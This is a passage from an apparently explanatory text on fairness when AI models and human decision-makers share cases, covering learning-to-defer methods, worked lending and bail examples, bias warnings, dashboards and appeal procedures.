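The loss measures how wrong a decision is, so each case adds only the loss of whoever decides it. Training adjusts both the model's decisions and which cases it passes to a person, to minimize the total loss. The older systems replaced the person's loss with a fixed penalty, which is equivalent only if the person is equally good at every case.

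Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to hand a case to the person whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right, given the information available to the model. They train the model by adding "defer" to its possible answers and rewarding that answer on past cases the person got right.

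The person's strengths also affect what the model should learn. Suppose a simple model can learn to judge either of two groups well, but not both, and the person already judges the larger group perfectly. A model trained on its own will trade off accuracy between the groups and may judge both badly. A model trained to work with this person should specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger group to the person.

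All this requires past cases with both the person's decision and the true outcome. A bank doesn't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so selective labels are a problem here too.

### How one group can lose

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Its lending model is unreliable for people with short credit records. The loan officer interviews applicants and is very good at judging those with short records, but only in group A.

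| Applicants | Number | Model's mistakes | Officer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, long record | 80 | 8 | 16 |
| Group A, short record | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Group B, long record | 40 | 4 | 8 |
| Group B, short record | 60 | 24 | 27 |

Of the 80 people with short credit records, the model misjudges 32 and the officer misjudges 29. A system that uses credit records but not group membership will therefore pass all 80 to the officer.

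| Who decides | Mistakes, group A | Mistakes, group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Officer decides everything | 18 | 35 | 53 |
| Officer decides all short records | 10 | 31 | 41 |
| Officer decides only group A's short records | 10 | 28 | 38 |

Passing on all the short records prevents three mistakes overall, but group B suffers three more mistakes than it would if the model decided every case. Group A gets all the benefit because the officer's average doesn't show how differently she treats the two groups.

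The rule in the last row avoids this and leads to the fewest mistakes. But the bank would have to interview people with short records from one group and not the other, which the law may forbid. The gap between the groups would also be larger, at 18 mistakes instead of 12 with the model alone, because the officer is good at judging difficult cases only in group A. Training the officer to judge group B's short records as accurately as group A's would help more than any rule for passing cases on.

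### Adding a fairness requirement

Madras and colleagues add a penalty to the total loss when false positive and false negative rates differ between groups. A weight sets how much the penalty counts. *Who Should Predict?* (2023), a later paper on deferral, offers a similar option to require equal error rates across groups.

Such a penalty can make decisions about one group worse without helping the other. Suppose the bank minimizes its mistakes plus a weight times the gap between the groups. No division of these cases gets group B below 28 mistakes, so with any weight above 1, the system does best by passing group A's long records to the officer and keeping the short ones. That raises group A's mistakes from 10 to 24, which closes most of the gap.

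Madras and colleagues used the COMPAS data and a set of health records, and simulated the person with a second model that had extra information. When the simulated judge was extremely biased, the system sent cases to the judge at different rates for the two racial groups to counteract the bias. In another test, the researchers made the judge unreliable by flipping 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The system then sent the judge more of the older defendants' cases, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the judge or a model alone.

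These results show that the method can find a decision-maker's weaknesses, but they are weak evidence of how much a court would gain from using it. The simulated judge in the COMPAS experiments knew whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, which is part of what the model was trying to predict. Rambachan's estimates for New York use real judges' decisions, so they are better evidence that automating only some cases can help.

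Charusaie and Samadi (2024) point out in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that a fair person and a fair model can form an unfair team. Suppose there are 100 harmless defendants in each of two groups, and a model and a judge would each wrongly flag 20 people per group if they decided every case alone. The model passes half of each group to the judge. In the first group, it passes on all 20 people it would have flagged and keeps all 20 the judge would have flagged, so the team wrongly flags no one. In the second group, it keeps the 20 it flags and passes on the 20 the judge flags, so the team wrongly flags 40.

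| Harmless defendants wrongly flagged | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| If the model decided all 100 | 20 | 20 |
| If the judge decided all 100 | 20 | 20 |
| By the model, among the 50 it keeps | 5 | 15 |
| By the judge, among the 50 passed on | 5 | 15 |
| By the two together | 10 | 30 |

The model and the judge each have the same false positive rate for both groups, but when they work as a team, the rate is three times as high for group B as for group A. The rule for dividing cases between them gives each the cases they are good at in group A, but the cases they are bad at in group B. An auditor who checked the model and the judge separately would miss this disparity.

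Charusaie and Samadi choose the model's decisions and the rule for passing cases to a person together. Their method estimates how each option, including passing the case on, would affect accuracy and the chosen fairness measure, then picks the best combination within a set limit on unfairness. On COMPAS and census income data, it kept closer to the limits than the methods they compared it with. The solution may need some randomness, so chance could decide which of two identical applicants gets a human decision.

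Many organizations don't know which group a person belongs to. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses group labels only in training. The system has a separate model for each group, such as older and younger patients. Another program learns from the image how much weight to give each model and whether the models, a clinician or both should decide. The researchers report better combinations of accuracy, fairness and clinicians' time than from methods that handle fairness and deferral to clinicians separately.

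Fairness requirements are optional, however. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a method that has none, and warns that the pattern of cases passed on could reveal demographic information about loan applicants. For example, if the officer at the bank above interviewed applicants with short records only when they belonged to group A, anyone who knew that such an applicant had been interviewed could work out her group.

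An organization can at least check how often cases from each group are passed to a person. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) does this for software that predicts how pupils will answer questions. The software made no prediction at similar rates for each gender (19–22%), but less often for pupils in Years 5 to 8 (15–18%) than in Years 9 to 11 (22–29%). These rates are hard to interpret on their own, because passing a case to a person helps if that person judges it better than the software and hurts if they judge it worse. An auditor therefore also has to compare the resulting mistakes across groups.

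### The cases can change the person

These methods treat the person's error rate as fixed, but it can depend on which cases she receives. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where one diagnosis made up about 3% of the training cases. When the methods sent a person about 10% of all images, they sent 38–48% of those with the rare diagnosis. A radiologist would therefore see that diagnosis in a far larger share of her cases than in ordinary work.

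In a test of how a lopsided caseload affects people, 226 online participants each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw an equal mix classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% when nine in ten galaxies were smooth and 79% when one in ten was. People also did worse on galaxies that weren't smooth when those made up most of what they saw.

Airport screeners tend to have the opposite problem, missing rare items because they seldom see them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a more even mix of cases and became suspicious of giving the same answer many times in a row, as students do in multiple-choice tests. When the mix was lopsided, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. The explanation is tentative, but it suggests an easy remedy: telling reviewers that their cases may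 be unbalanced.

The experiment concerned kinds of galaxy, not groups of people. But suppose a filter sends a moderator mostly posts that break the rules. If she starts approving some of them because so many removals seem improbable, the approved posts will harm the people they attack.

### A fairer prediction and a biased person

In most courts and companies, a person sees the model's prediction and makes every decision herself. A prediction that looks fairer on its own can then lead to less fair decisions. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) proves that this can happen when the decision-maker overestimates the difference between two groups.

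Suppose a manager estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well applicants with identical résumés will perform. Men with this résumé average 72 and women 70, but she believes the averages are 75 and 65. Her company could give her either a prediction that ignores sex or one calculated separately for men and women.

| | Estimate for a man | Estimate for a woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager without a model | 75 | 65 | 10 |
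| Prediction that ignores sex | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Manager who sees that prediction | 75.75 | 65.75 | 10 |
| Separate predictions | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Manager who sees those predictions | 72.75 | 68.75 | 4 |

The manager learns from the prediction of 71 that applicants like these are slightly better than she thought, so she raises both estimates. It gives her no reason to change her mind about the difference between men and women, so she still relies on the same stereotype. The separate predictions contradict that stereotype. If the company compared the two models without considering how the manager uses them, it would choose the one that ignores sex, because its gap is zero. Her final estimates would then differ by 10 points instead of 4.

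With separate predictions, the gap in her estimates is a weighted average:

gap = w × believed gap + (1 − w) × true gap, where w = σ²/(σ² + mτ²)

Here m is the number of past employees of each sex that the prediction is based on, σ is how widely individual performance varies, and τ is how unsure the manager is of her beliefs about each group. The table uses σ = 10, τ = 5 and m = 12, so w is 0.25 and the gap is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4. With 400 past employees of each sex, the gap would be about 2.1.

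The result depends on the manager being mistaken but willing to learn. Better information won't change her choice if she prefers men regardless of their performance or is completely certain of her beliefs. The law may also forbid the company from using sex in its predictions. And the true gap of 2 points could come from past discrimination, for example if women received less training, and the separate predictions would then perpetuate that discrimination.

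Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed how others had done on a math test. Participants saw each test-taker's sex, age and education, along with an average score for similar people. This average either combined men and women or was calculated separately for each sex. With combined averages, participants guessed that men had done better overall, although women had actually done better. With separate averages, their guesses for men and women were about equal.

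These results are preliminary. Participants seem to have misjudged how education and age relate to scores for each sex. The cause wasn't a simple prejudice against women, since participants given combined averages rated the sexes about equally when the men and women had the same mix of ages and education. The separate averages helped, even though they didn't lead participants to recognize that women had done better.

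### Warning people about bias

Another approach is to show the person how biased the model is. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 American lay participants to decide whether to grant parole. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation from an "AI," and some with both a recommendation and a chart warning of the "AI's" ethnic bias.

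Instead of using a real model, the researchers constructed recommendations that favored no group and were right half the time, and they used random numbers to make the charts. They also adjusted the COMPAS data so that each sex and ethnic group had the same criminal histories and base rate. For each participant, they measured the gap in accuracy between men and women and between Black and white candidates.

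| | Alone | With balanced advice | With advice and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Average accuracy gap by ethnicity, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance, with no bias | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the warnings significantly reduced sex and ethnic bias compared with unaided decisions, and marginally improved on balanced advice. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants found the system harder to use with the charts. When asked which group the bias harmed, they were right 60% of the time.

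The last row of the table is a reason to doubt the main conclusion. A participant deciding alone judged only four men and four women, so one extra mistake about a woman produced a gap of 25 points. With 32 decisions, one extra mistake produced a gap of about 6. Because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap, gaps produced by chance didn't cancel out. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would on average show gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, very close to the gaps they found. They say that a simulation before the study found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but a new experiment with equal numbers would be much better evidence.

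Warnings also help only if people understand them. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard called FairAware with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. It showed how a job recommendation system treated 10,000 invented candidates. The researchers had built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency. For each group, the dashboard displayed four measures of fairness and an overall score.

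Participants chose a trait and named the group that the system treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female." Human resources employees did no better than job seekers, and their years of experience made no difference. People who spent longer on the task did better.

Participants had the most trouble understanding what the numbers meant. Their median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was 40% before they used it and 43% afterward, and a high score didn't predict whether they found the worst-treated group. Those already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better, but their test scores were hardly any higher. When participants had to investigate the cause of a bias, only ten used the page that showed how traits were related.

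A dashboard can help a recruiter notice that the system suggests too few jobs to older applicants. To decide what to do, she also needs to know whether the disparity comes from age itself or, say, from employment gaps. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension questions within the software, which seems wise if employers will rely on people's answers.

### Overrides, separate questions and appeals

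An organization can also change the procedure around the model by reviewing how staff override its recommendations, assigning different questions to the person and the model, or letting people appeal decisions.

| Arrangement | Failure it can prevent | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing overrides | Staff correct the model more often, or more generously, for one group | Staff accept a biased recommendation |
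| Separate questions | Staff count a fact the model has already counted, or let its score replace other considerations | The model's estimate is wrong |
| Appeal | The decision rests on a false record or ignores something unusual | The person harmed doesn't appeal, or has no right to |

The best evidence for reviewing overrides comes from Kentucky and Allegheny County, which show that staff can widen or narrow a racial gap when they override recommendations. But neither case included a comparison between an organization that reviews overrides and one that doesn't. A review should also include a random sample of the recommendations that staff accepted, because a review of overrides alone would miss the mistakes of someone who accepts every recommendation.

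If a risk tool and a judge answer separate questions, the tool might estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court, while the judge decides how much harm jail would do to him and his family. The judge would not adjust the estimate for the seriousness of the charge, because the tool already includes it. This would address the problem in Green and Chen's experiments, where a precise risk figure seemed to make people give less weight to other considerations. However, the judge might know something relevant to the risk that the estimate leaves out, so she would need a way to report it.

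The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, and some of it points to a risk. Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment suggests that a platform where people supply the facts and a program applies the rule would probably punish more users than those people would have chosen to. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the verdict as well as the facts.

Appeals can add information that both the model and the reviewer lack. An applicant may know that a debt on her record belongs to someone else, and the amputee could have corrected the assessor's report of "no foot problems". European law gives people a way to contest many fully automated decisions. But a right to appeal isn't evidence that appeals make decisions fairer, and appeals can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a bank wrongly rejects 100 people from each of two groups. Half of those in group A appeal, but only a tenth of those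 in group B do, and the bank corrects 80% of the mistakes that people appeal. That leaves 60 people wrongly rejected in group A and 92 in group B.

Appeals also tend to expose only wrongful refusals and removals, because hardly anyone complains about getting a loan they can't repay. When Facebook left the pet post up, its author had nothing to appeal, and the people it demeaned could at most report it. Giving the model and the moderator separate questions might have worked better. A model could have detected that the photograph showed a child and no animal, and a moderator with enough authority could have decided what "pet" meant. Reviewing overrides might also have helped, if Facebook had counted the manager's refusal to act on Ferguson's judgment as an override.
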